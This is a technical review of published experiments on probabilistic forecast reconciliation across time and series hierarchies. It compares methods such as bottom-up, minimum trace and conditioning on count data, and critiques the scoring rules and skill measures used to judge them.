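| Data | Series | Levels | Bottom-up | Full estimated covariance | Filtered correlations | Equal variances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity generation by source | 23 | Day, week | −2% | −2% | −4% | −2% |
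| Demand at smart fridges | 122 | Day, five-day week | +4% | +1% | 0% | −1% |
| M3 competition | 756 | Quarter, year | −9% | −13% | −19% | −11% |
| Australian prison population | 8 | Quarter, year | −40% | −30% | −1% | −14% |
| Australian tourism | 525 | Month, quarter | +1% | −2% | −1% | −1% |

No method is best on every dataset, and most changes outside the M3 and prison data are small. The large changes on the prison data are uncertain because there are only eight series, each with 12 annual totals, and the standard errors for bottom-up and the full covariance matrix are 12 and 14 percentage points. Equal variances never did worse than the base forecasts, so they are a cautious choice when the series are too short to estimate anything more complex.

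### Australian GDP

In 2023, Girolimetto and colleagues tested predictive distributions on two large datasets. Their forecasts must add up both across related series and across time, so some of the improvement at each level comes from linking the series rather than from linking quarters and years.

The first dataset contains 95 quarterly series from Australia's national accounts, from late 1984 to early 2018. Automatic ARIMA models forecast one year ahead by quarter, half-year and year. The forecast origin moved one quarter at a time for 91 origins, which cover only about 23 separate years. The reference is a base forecast whose scenarios come from resampling past errors. Relative to it, the reconciled forecasts scored:

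| Reconciliation | CRPS: quarter | CRPS: half-year | CRPS: year | Energy score: quarter | Energy score: half-year | Energy score: year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Across series with one variance each, then bottom-up over time | −1.4% | −5.8% | −13.4% | −4.6% | −9.6% | −19.3% |
| Both at once, one variance for each series and level | −1.6% | −6.2% | −14.0% | −4.2% | −9.2% | −18.8% |
| Both at once, correlations between series at each level | +3.4% | −0.9% | −8.6% | +0.4% | −4.0% | −14.0% |
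| Both at once, correlations between the quarterly errors | +6.8% | +2.1% | −6.6% | +5.3% | +0.7% | −9.6% |

Every method improves the annual forecasts, but both methods that estimate correlations score worse than the base forecasts at the quarterly level. The one that estimates them from the quarterly errors also scores worse at the half-yearly level. With 95 series there are thousands of correlations to estimate, and the earliest forecasts are based on ten years of data. The annual scores alone would give no reason to reject either method.

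The method in the first row of the table sums quarterly forecasts and uses no annual or half-yearly model. It does almost as well as the method in the second row, which uses all levels, so the longer-period models added very little. Both methods were significantly better than the base forecasts at every level in Girolimetto and colleagues' rank test, though related series such as household income and total income do not provide independent evidence.

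Skill rises from quarter to year roughly as it did in the earlier random walk example, where bottom-up forecasting had a skill of 7% for two-period totals and 15% for four-period totals. The match is not exact because the half-yearly score includes a second half-year and the series also grow. Still, much of the pattern could appear even if no annual model were badly fitted.

Girolimetto and colleagues also replaced the resampled errors with normal distributions. To get more past errors for estimating them, they applied the fitted annual model to years starting in every quarter, which gives about four times as many annual errors. For the method with one variance for each series and level, the results were:

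| | Quarter | Half-year | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal base forecasts, compared with the resampled ones | −2.9% | −2.4% | −1.9% |
| Reconciled normal forecasts, compared with the resampled base | −4.6% | −9.4% | −17.0% |
| Reconciled normal forecasts, compared with the normal base | −1.8% | −7.2% | −15.4% |

In the published comparison with the resampled base, the improvements attributed to reconciliation come partly from using the normal distribution. At the quarterly level, this choice of distribution matters more than reconciliation. At the annual level, it matters much less.

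### Australian tourism

The second dataset counts the nights that Australians spent away from home. It has 525 monthly series, from the national total down to 76 regions, each divided by purpose of travel. The training data began in 1998, and the forecast origin moved one month at a time from the end of 2008 to the end of 2015. Exponential smoothing models of the logarithms supplied the base forecasts, up to 12 months ahead. The table gives the change in CRPS relative to base forecasts with resampled errors:

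| Reconciliation | Resampled errors: month | Resampled errors: quarter | Resampled errors: year | Normal: month | Normal: quarter | Normal: year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% | −2.8% | −2.7% | −3.1% |
| Across series, then bottom-up over time | −2.4% | +4.1% | +16.3% | −3.8% | −2.6% | −3.5% |
| Both at once, structural weights | −3.0% | −1.4% | −1.8% | −3.7% | −3.5% | −5.7% |
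| Both at once, one variance for each series and level | −4.8% | −1.7% | +2.5% | −4.3% | −3.8% | −5.3% |
| Both at once, correlations between series at each level | −5.1% | −2.8% | +0.2% | −4.6% | −4.3% | −6.5% |
| Both at once, correlations from the most detailed series | −1.2% | −0.1% | −1.3% | +1.2% | +2.2% | +1.9% |

Annual gains are much smaller for tourism than for GDP. With normal distributions, the best method improves on its own base forecasts by 1.9% for months and 3.5% for years. Tourism has a strong seasonal pattern, and the monthly models seem to have added less information about the year than the quarterly GDP models did. The datasets also differ in base model, number of series and levels, so the comparison cannot show why the gains are smaller.

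For bottom-up over time, generating scenarios from resampled errors instead of normal distributions makes the monthly score about 1% worse but the annual score about 20% worse. Scoring only the monthly forecasts would have missed this problem. The larger annual loss could come from a small bias shared by all months or from a mistake about how their errors are correlated, because adding up the months amplifies both.

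The methods also rank differently under the energy score and the CRPS. With normal distributions, the version that takes correlations from the most detailed series has the worst CRPS in the table, 1.9% above the reference for annual forecasts, but the best annual energy score, 26.5% below the reference. Of the 525 series, 380 are regional, and the geometric mean of the CRPS gives each of them the same weight as the national total. The energy score adds up squared distances in visitor nights, so a few large series dominate it. This method probably improved the forecasts for large areas and worsened those for small ones. A national tourism board and a small region could therefore reasonably choose different methods.

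Structural weights, which use no past errors, improved the CRPS at all three levels in both halves of the table. Their energy score was 6% to 18% better than the reference with normal distributions but 3% to 10% worse with resampled errors.

### Wind power and electricity load

Jeon, Panagiotelis and Petropoulos (2018), in *Reconciliation of probabilistic forecasts with an application to wind power*, forecast the output of two wind farms in Crete for the next 24 hours. They divided each day into periods of 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8, 12 and 24 hours, which gives 60 forecasts a day. Of the 2006 data, they used six months to fit the models, three months to choose the best model for each level, and October to December for the test. The models forecast wind speed, and sometimes direction, and convert these forecasts into power.

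They expressed every forecast as average output per hour in megawatts, which makes scores easier to compare across levels. If hourly point forecasts are averaged to get the daily one, the absolute error cannot grow:

$$\left|\frac1k\sum_{t=1}^{k}e_t\right|\le\frac1k\sum_{t=1}^{k}|e_t|$$

Here e_t is the error in hour t. The mean absolute error of the base forecasts barely fell with this averaging, from 2.59 MW for single hours to 2.55 MW for whole days. The daily models were evidently weak, because averaging the medians of the hourly forecasts would give a daily error of at most 2.59 MW and normally much less. With bottom-up scenarios, the median forecast for the day had an error of about 1.9 MW.

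To build scenarios for all levels together, Jeon and colleagues had to decide which simulated values belong together. One option shuffles the values, which treats the hours as independent. Another sorts them, so that the highest value for each hour goes with the highest values for all other periods. Sorting assumes that all periods rise and fall together perfectly. The table shows changes relative to the base forecasts, averaged over the two farms:

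| Length of period | Base CRPS (MW) | Bottom-up, shuffled: CRPS | Bottom-up, shuffled: absolute error | Bottom-up, sorted: CRPS | Cross-validated weights, sorted: CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 1.69 | −6% | −25% | −21% | −25% |
| 12 hours | 1.75 | +5% | −11% | −13% | −15% |
| 8 hours | 1.72 | +14% | −1% | −6% | −8% |
| 4 hours | 1.76 | +7% | −1% | −5% | −7% |
| 2 hours | 1.70 | +6% | +4% | +1% | −1% |
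| 1 hour | 1.74 | +1% | 0% | 0% | −1% |

For 12-hour periods, the shuffled forecasts have an 11% lower absolute error than the base forecasts but a 5% higher CRPS. Their median is better, but their spread is too narrow because shuffling makes windy and calm hours cancel out far more than they do in reality. Wind usually stays strong or weak for several hours, so sorting is closer to the truth, although it exaggerates this persistence by assuming perfect dependence between hours.

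Sorting also makes the quantiles of the average equal the average of the quantiles. Because averaging cannot increase the pinball loss, the CRPS of the sorted bottom-up forecasts, measured in hourly averages, cannot get worse as hours are combined into longer periods. It falls steadily from 1.74 MW for one hour to 1.34 MW for 24 hours.

Jeon and colleagues also used the simulated paths without shuffling them, which should preserve the real dependence between hours, but the results were almost the same as with shuffling. The paths apparently contained very little of that dependence, perhaps because much of the randomness came from converting wind speed into power.

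The choice of scenarios mattered even more when levels were combined. One method gives equal weight to all 60 forecasts once they are in the same units. Its daily CRPS was 2% worse than the base when the simulated paths kept their original order, but 22% better when the values were sorted. In absolute error, the two versions were 24% and 30% better than the base. Averaging forecasts treated as independent narrows the distribution each time, and of the two measures only the CRPS penalises this.

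The last column of the table uses weights chosen to minimise the CRPS over the three validation months. For one farm, almost all the weight was on the two-hour forecasts. Daily CRPS fell by 27% at that farm and by 21% at the other. Both figures come from the same three months on the same island, so results could differ in another season.

In 2019 the same team added hourly electricity load in Boston, with a full test year to October 2018. They removed the daily and weekly patterns before fitting the models and added them back afterwards. For the load data, the weak base forecasts were the hourly ones. With sorted scenarios, bottom-up worsened the daily CRPS by 28% relative to the base, whereas at the wind farms it had improved the score by about 20%. Equal weights improved the daily score by 21% and the joint energy score of the 24 hourly forecasts by 33%. For wind, the same weights barely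 changed the hourly score.

| Data | Bottom-up: day | Equal weights: day | Equal weights: hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind, Rokas | −21% | −25% | −2% |
| Wind, Aeolos | −20% | −19% | 0% |
| Electricity load, Boston | +28% | −21% | −33% |

Equal weights improve the daily forecasts by similar amounts for all three series, but for different reasons. At the wind farms, the hourly models corrected a poor daily forecast. In Boston, the models for longer periods corrected the hourly forecasts, and combining the levels also improved the daily ones. Scores at a single level would not have shown this difference.

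### Neural networks trained to be coherent

In all these experiments, the forecaster fits the models first and reconciles their forecasts afterwards. *Coherent Probabilistic Forecasting of Temporal Hierarchies* (Rangapuram, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) combines both steps in one neural network. The network learns from many series at once and passes information between aggregation levels. A fixed formula then projects its forecasts onto values that add up across levels. Because this projection is part of the network, training can adjust the forecasts to work well after reconciliation.

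Rangapuram and colleagues report that reconciliation within the network also improved forecasts for the shorter periods. This agrees with the M3 and Boston results, where forecasts for longer periods helped correct those for shorter ones, but not with the GDP results, where quarterly gains were small or negative.

*GMP-AR* (2024) proposes a competing network and criticises the earlier one for connecting every period with every other. It argues that useful information passes only between a period and the longer period that contains it, so the other connections would add noise. This seems too strong for many series, since January's sales can help to forecast February's although neither month contains the other. Still, fewer connections leave less to learn, which could help when there are few series.

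Such networks make skill relative to the base forecast harder to interpret. A base forecast normally comes from a model fitted to be accurate on its own. If training optimizes only the reconciled forecasts, the forecasts before the projection need not be accurate, and comparing the two could greatly exaggerate the benefit of coherence. A fairer reference is the same network retrained without the projection, with separate scores for each level.

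## Experiments on counts

A part that sells less than once a month is harder to score than wool production or wind power. Its sales have a skewed distribution, with many zeros and an occasional large order, and its monthly median is often zero. A normal distribution fits such data badly because it gives probability to negative sales. Suppose again that monthly demand is Poisson with a mean of 0.6. The table compares 90% intervals from the true distribution with intervals from a normal distribution that has the same mean and variance:

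| | Month, mean 0.6 | Year, mean 7.2 |
|---|---|---|
| True interval | 0 to 2 | 3 to 12 |
| Normal interval | −0.67 to 1.87 | 2.79 to 11.61 |
| Expected interval score, true | 2.5 | 10.9 |
| Expected interval score, normal | 3.4 | 11.1 |
| Cost of the normal distribution | 34% | 2% |

Assuming a normal distribution harms annual forecasts much less than monthly ones, because a sum of many small counts is closer to normal. A method designed for counts can therefore have a large advantage for months and almost none for years, even if the normal forecasts have the right mean and variance at both levels.

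### Reconciliation by conditioning

Minimum trace reconciliation can turn counts into fractions or negative numbers, and if the results are rounded, they may no longer add up. Zhang, Panagiotelis and Kang (2023), in *Discrete forecast reconciliation*, give the example of 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8, which rounds to 0 + 0 = 1. For carmakers that plan in whole cars, *Automobile demand forecasting* (2025) uses integer programming to find whole-number forecasts that add up, but these are still point forecasts.

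Corani and colleagues reconcile whole distributions by conditioning. They start with the forecasts for the shortest periods and list every combination of values. They then multiply the probability of each combination by the probabilities that the longer-period forecasts give to its totals, and rescale the results to sum to one:

$$\tilde p(b)\;\propto\;\hat p_1(b_1)\cdots\hat p_m(b_m)\prod_{u}\hat p_u\big(\text{total of } b \text{ over period } u\big)$$

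Here b is a list of values for the m shortest periods, and u runs over all the longer periods. In their smallest example, each half-year has either no sales or one sale, with equal probability. The annual forecast gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3 to totals of 0, 1 and 2:

| Half-year 1 | Half-year 2 | Year | Probability from the half-years | Multiplied by the annual forecast | Reconciled |
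|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.42 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.050 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.050 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.075 | 0.25 |

The products sum to 0.30, so dividing by 0.30 gives the last column. The probability of a year without sales is now 0.42, between the 0.25 implied by the half-years and the 0.50 in the annual forecast. The half-years were independent but now have a correlation of about 0.31, because the annual forecast gives a total of 1 a lower probability than 0 or 2.

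*Reconciling Hierarchical Forecasts via Bayes' Rule* (2019) presents the version for normal distributions, which coincides with minimum trace reconciliation. This version treats each longer-period forecast as a noisy observation of a sum.

With counts, conditioning can change forecasts that already agree. If the annual forecast above had been 0.25, 0.50 and 0.25, as the half-year forecasts imply, conditioning would still have raised the probability of one sale from 50% to 67%. This happens because conditioning treats the annual forecast as independent evidence, although both forecasts come from the same past sales.

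For skewed distributions, this sharpening also lowers the mean. Zambon's (2022) doctoral thesis, *Probabilistic forecast reconciliation: theory, algorithm, and applications*, gives an example with Poisson forecasts of mean 0.5 and 0.8 for the parts and 1.5 for the total. Reconciliation lowers these means to 0.43, 0.68 and 1.11. Even if the total's forecast mean were 1.3, equal to the sum of the parts, reconciliation would lower it to 1.01. *Properties of the reconciled distributions for Gaussian and count forecasts* (2023) explains that reconciliation shortens the long right tails, so low forecasts at different levels reinforce each other.

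The effect is small for large counts, and it reverses for the parts if the forecasts disagree strongly. When Zambon raised the total's mean to 6, reconciliation increased the variances of the two parts from 0.5 and 0.8 to 0.81 and 1.13. With normal distributions, reconciliation never increases a variance.

### Car parts

Corani and colleagues tested conditioning with 219 series of monthly car-part sales, 53 series of US syphilis cases and 135 series of monthly hospital patients. They chose series that never reached 30 in a month and had an average gap of less than two months between non-zero values. By a stricter standard definition, 94% of the car-part series were intermittent, compared with 47% of the syphilis series and none of the hospital series.

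They forecast each series at six levels, from one month to one year, and held back the last year for testing. The base forecasts came from autoregressive count models with a negative binomial distribution, which allows more variation than the Poisson. They then used conditioning to combine 12 monthly forecasts with 16 forecasts for longer periods. They compared the result with the base forecasts and with a reconciliation that assumes normal distributions.

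The table shows the symmetric skill of conditioning for car parts, where positive values mean an improvement. RPS is the ranked probability score:

| Length of period | Over base: MASE | Over base: 90% interval score | Over base: RPS | Over normal: MASE | Over normal: 90% interval score | Over normal: RPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.43 |
| Two months | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.37 |
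| Quarter | 0.00 | 0.58 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| Four months | 0.18 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.42 |
| Half-year | 0.09 | 0.85 | 0.43 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| Year | 0.80 | 1.22 | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.25 | 1.14 |

The monthly MASE skill over the base is zero because both medians are usually zero. A change in the distribution that leaves the median in place does not affect MASE, but it can affect the interval score. For example, if reconciliation lowers the upper end of an interval from 3 to 2, the symmetric skill is 0.40 in every month with sales of 2 or fewer, which is close to the 0.38 in the table.

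The annual medians are usually above zero, so they can change, and such changes affect MASE. The annual base forecasts were also probably very poor, because each model was fitted to only about three annual totals. When both intervals contain the outcome, a skill of 1.22 means the new interval is only a quarter as wide as the old one.

The normal method already achieves most of the gain in the annual interval score. But its annual median is no better than the base median, so conditioning has a MASE skill of 0.89 over the normal method and 0.80 over the base forecasts. Corani and colleagues attribute the normal method's poor point forecasts to its failure to capture skewness, since its median always equals its mean.

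They also tried a simple repair, which removes the negative part of each monthly normal distribution and then adds up the months. Relative to the unrepaired method, its interval-score skill was 0.27 for months but −0.56 for years. Removing the negative values improves the monthly intervals but raises the mean, and this bias accumulates over the year. For a normal distribution with the mean and variance of the Poisson example, the monthly mean rises from 0.60 to 0.89, so the annual mean rises from 7.2 to 10.7.

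The energy score for the whole hierarchy also improved, with a skill of 0.34 over the base forecasts and 0.27 over the normal method. However, Corani and colleagues state an exponent of 2, and with that exponent the score measures only the accuracy of the forecast means.

### Syphilis cases and hospital patients

Results for the other two datasets do not show the same rise from month to year. These are the skills of conditioning over the base forecasts:

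| Length of period | Syphilis: MASE | Syphilis: 90% interval score | Syphilis: RPS | Hospital: MASE | Hospital: 90% interval score | Hospital: RPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month | 0.03 | 0.41 | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Two months | 0.09 | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.00 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Quarter | 0.07 | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| Four months | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
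| Half-year | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.37 | 0.00 | −0.05 | 0.01 |
| Year | 0.01 | −0.03 | 0.22 | 0.04 | −0.38 | −0.08 |

For syphilis, skill on the interval score falls steadily as the periods get longer. For hospital patients, the average skill over the six levels is only 0.03. Corani and colleagues take this as confirmation that reconciliation is useful, but the average includes a loss at the annual level. For a single pair of scores, a skill of −0.38 means that the new score is 47% worse.

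The hospital counts are large enough for a normal distribution to fit well, and conditioning performs almost the same as the normal method on them. The loss at the annual level therefore probably comes from an assumption both methods make, that the errors of different months, and of forecasts at different levels, are independent. In the earlier quarterly example, a 90% annual interval covered only 66% of outcomes when all three levels made the same error. With six levels, it would cover only 50%.

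The same narrowing could help with car parts, where the annual base intervals were probably far too wide. The hospital series are seven years long on average, so their annual models were fitted to about twice as many totals as those for car parts, and their intervals had less excess width to remove.

### A skill score that favours narrow intervals

Corani and colleagues found that the reconciled intervals were sometimes too short. Their skill score can hide this problem because it averages the skill of single outcomes. Suppose the base interval is 0 to 3 and the reconciled interval is 0 to 2. Sales are 3 in one month out of ten and at most 2 in the others:

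| | Base | Reconciled | Symmetric skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval score when sales are 0 to 2 | 3 | 2 | 0.40 |
| Interval score when sales are 3 | 3 | 22 | −1.52 |
| Average | 3 | 4 | 0.21 |

The reconciled interval has a 33% worse average score but a positive average skill. Because symmetric skill cannot fall below −2, a miss with a very large penalty lowers the average little more than one with a moderate penalty. The average skill stays positive until sales exceed the new upper limit about 21% of the time, whereas the narrower interval has the better average interval score only when they exceed it less than 5% of the time. Some of the reported improvement on car parts could therefore come from intervals that are too narrow. Coverage at each level would help show whether it does, but the published tables do not include it.

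MASE skill has a related problem when the base median is zero. In a month without sales, the base error is zero, so any method with a median above zero gets a skill of −2, whether its median is 0.1 or 100. In the Poisson example, forecasting 0.6 instead of zero gives an average symmetric skill of −0.78, although it raises the expected absolute error by only 10%. The skill of conditioning relative to the normal method may therefore exaggerate how much more accurate its monthly forecasts were.

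One annual outcome per series is also weak evidence, even with 219 car parts, because a fall in demand across the industry could affect many of them in the same year. The tables give no standard errors.

### The same method on more series

The original calculation took two to three minutes per series because it drew its samples one after another. *Efficient probabilistic reconciliation of forecasts for real-valued and count time series* (Zambon, Azzimonti and Corani, 2022) introduced a faster method that draws many values at once and weights them by how well they agree with the longer-period forecasts. In Zambon's thesis, reconciling a simulated hierarchy of 52 weeks and 46 longer periods took 2 seconds instead of 40 minutes.

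This speed made a larger test practical. Zambon used 1,046 car-part series, with looser selection rules, and 50 syphilis series that started from weeks instead of months. The next table compares the skill of conditioning over the base in the two studies:

| Data | Series | MASE: shortest period | MASE: year | 90% interval score: shortest period | 90% interval score: year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
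| Car parts, Corani and colleagues | 219 | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.38 | 1.22 |
| Car parts, Zambon | 1,046 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Syphilis by month, Corani and colleagues | 53 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.41 | −0.03 |
| Syphilis by week, Zambon | 50 | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.46 | −0.23 |
| Hospital, Corani and colleagues | 135 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.12 | −0.38 |

The large annual gain appears only in the first row. In Zambon's larger car-part sample, skill is about the same for months and years. Another version of the method uses the simulated base forecasts directly instead of fitting a negative binomial distribution to them. Its interval-score skill falls from 0.63 for months to 0.22 for years.

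Zambon also changed the base model, always using one past value, whereas Corani and colleagues had let a statistical criterion choose how many to use. The selection of series or the base model could explain the difference, and either could matter a great deal because each series has about three annual totals. Either way, the first result only weakly supports a general rule that reconciliation helps annual counts most.

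The two syphilis experiments agree better. In both, the intervals improve for short periods, and the improvement disappears or reverses for the year. But the experiments use mostly the same data, so the second is only a partial check on the first.

### When the median stays at zero

Later work more strongly supports the explanation of the zero MASE skill. Zambon's thesis applies conditioning to daily counts of extreme movements in the price of insurance against company defaults. The data cover 3,508 days, with counts for five economic sectors and their total, so the forecasts add up across sectors instead of over time. In each sector, at least 73% of days had no extreme event.

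For the total, the skill on absolute error was −0.02, while the skill on the 90% interval score was 0.87. The average interval shrank from 6.9 to 3.3 events, and coverage fell from 96.2% to 91.1%. The base intervals were therefore too wide, and the narrower ones contained close to the intended 90% of outcomes. The test has thousands of outcomes for the total, compared with one annual outcome per car part.

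The skill on squared error was 0.82, but it should be interpreted with more caution. On a day without events, the squared error is the square of the forecast mean, so cutting the mean by a third gives a skill of 0.77 even if the mean was already tiny.

MASE is nearly useless for choosing between methods when data are very sparse. In *fable.intermittent*, Damato, Zambon and colleagues (2026) compared 11 forecasting methods on 5,000 monthly series of spare parts for Britain's Royal Air Force, in which 90% of the values are zero. They scored forecasts of five quantiles, from the median upwards, and scaled the losses by past changes in each series. Seven methods tied on the median with a loss of 0.316, but their losses on the 99.5% quantile ranged from 0.209 to 0.241, a difference that matters when deciding how many spares to keep.

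The two methods based on normal distributions had median losses of 0.536 and 0.549. Even so, one of them tied for second place on RMSSE, the squared-error counterpart of MASE. Its mean forecasts were good, but its medians were too high for data that are mostly zero.

### Moving probability instead of discarding it

Conditioning discards combinations that do not add up. In the half-year example, only 30% of the original probability was on combinations consistent with the annual total, and conditioning rescaled that 30% to 100%. Zhang and colleagues instead move the remaining probability to the nearest combinations that do add up. Their method learns from past forecasts and outcomes how to divide that probability, so it can correct some mistakes in the base forecasts, including the assumption that periods are independent.

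The experiments measure accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between each possible count's forecast probability and its outcome, coded as one if that count occurred and zero if it did not. Unlike the ranked probability score, it ignores how far the forecast is from the observed count. If the observed count is 2, putting all the probability on 1 scores as badly as putting it all on 10.

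One test used weekly crime counts in 231 small areas of Washington, D.C., together with totals over four weeks. Another simulated a week of daily values that were each zero or one. The scores below are multiplied by 100, and lower is better:

| Data and level | Base | Bottom-up | Learned method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crime, one week | 34.34 | 34.34 | 34.25 |
| Crime, four weeks | 58.36 | 58.02 | 58.09 |
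| Crime, all values jointly | 73.73 | 67.75 | 67.85 |
| Simulation, one day (average of seven) | 42.73 | 42.73 | 42.52 |
| Simulation, one week | 82.58 | 83.48 | 83.11 |
| Simulation, all values jointly | 99.54 | 97.77 | 97.74 |

At each level of the crime data, the learned method improves on the base forecasts by half a percent or less. It improves the joint score by 8%, but so does bottom-up forecasting. Most of the joint gain evidently comes from removing impossible combinations, such as no crimes in any week and two in the month. Zhang and colleagues found the improvements over the base forecasts statistically significant at every level, using 3,696 tests. Those tests cover only 16 forecast origins in one city, so they provide much less information than 3,696 independent tests would.

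The method also quickly becomes impractical. Four weeks with at most two crimes each already require 9,342 weights and about five minutes of training. Twelve months with larger counts would have far too many combinations.

### Keeping the forecasts for the parts

Comiskey leaves the most detailed forecasts unchanged and shifts the distributions of the totals. In a test on weekly syphilis cases by state, region and country, its ranked probability score for the national total was 4% worse than with conditioning. Its energy score for the whole hierarchy was about 1% better, but this difference was not significant over 26 weeks.

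Adding up the state forecasts gave a ranked probability score five times as high as conditioning did, but a Brier score 43% lower. The two scores therefore lead to opposite conclusions about whether the national forecast needs correcting. The ranked probability score is more useful for planning medical supplies, because an error of 50 cases matters more than an error of one.

Many hierarchies contain both small counts and large totals. Zambon, Azzimonti and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic reconciliation of mixed-type hierarchical time series*, extend probabilistic reconciliation to this case. Damato and colleagues tried several such methods on daily sales of 118 pasta products, four brands and their total. Averaged over all series, conditioning changed the quantile losses as follows:

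| Quantile | Base | Conditioning | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.421 | 0.413 | −2% |
| 75% | 0.433 | 0.419 | −3% |
| 83.5% | 0.380 | 0.367 | −3% |
| 97.5% | 0.138 | 0.139 | +1% |
| 99.5% | 0.052 | 0.057 | +10% |

The forecasts improved except in the upper tail, which is consistent with conditioning's tendency to shorten right tails too much. The score of a 90% interval might miss most of this loss of accuracy, because the interval's upper end is the 95% quantile. A shop that wants to run out of stock on only one day in 200 would do better with the base forecasts.
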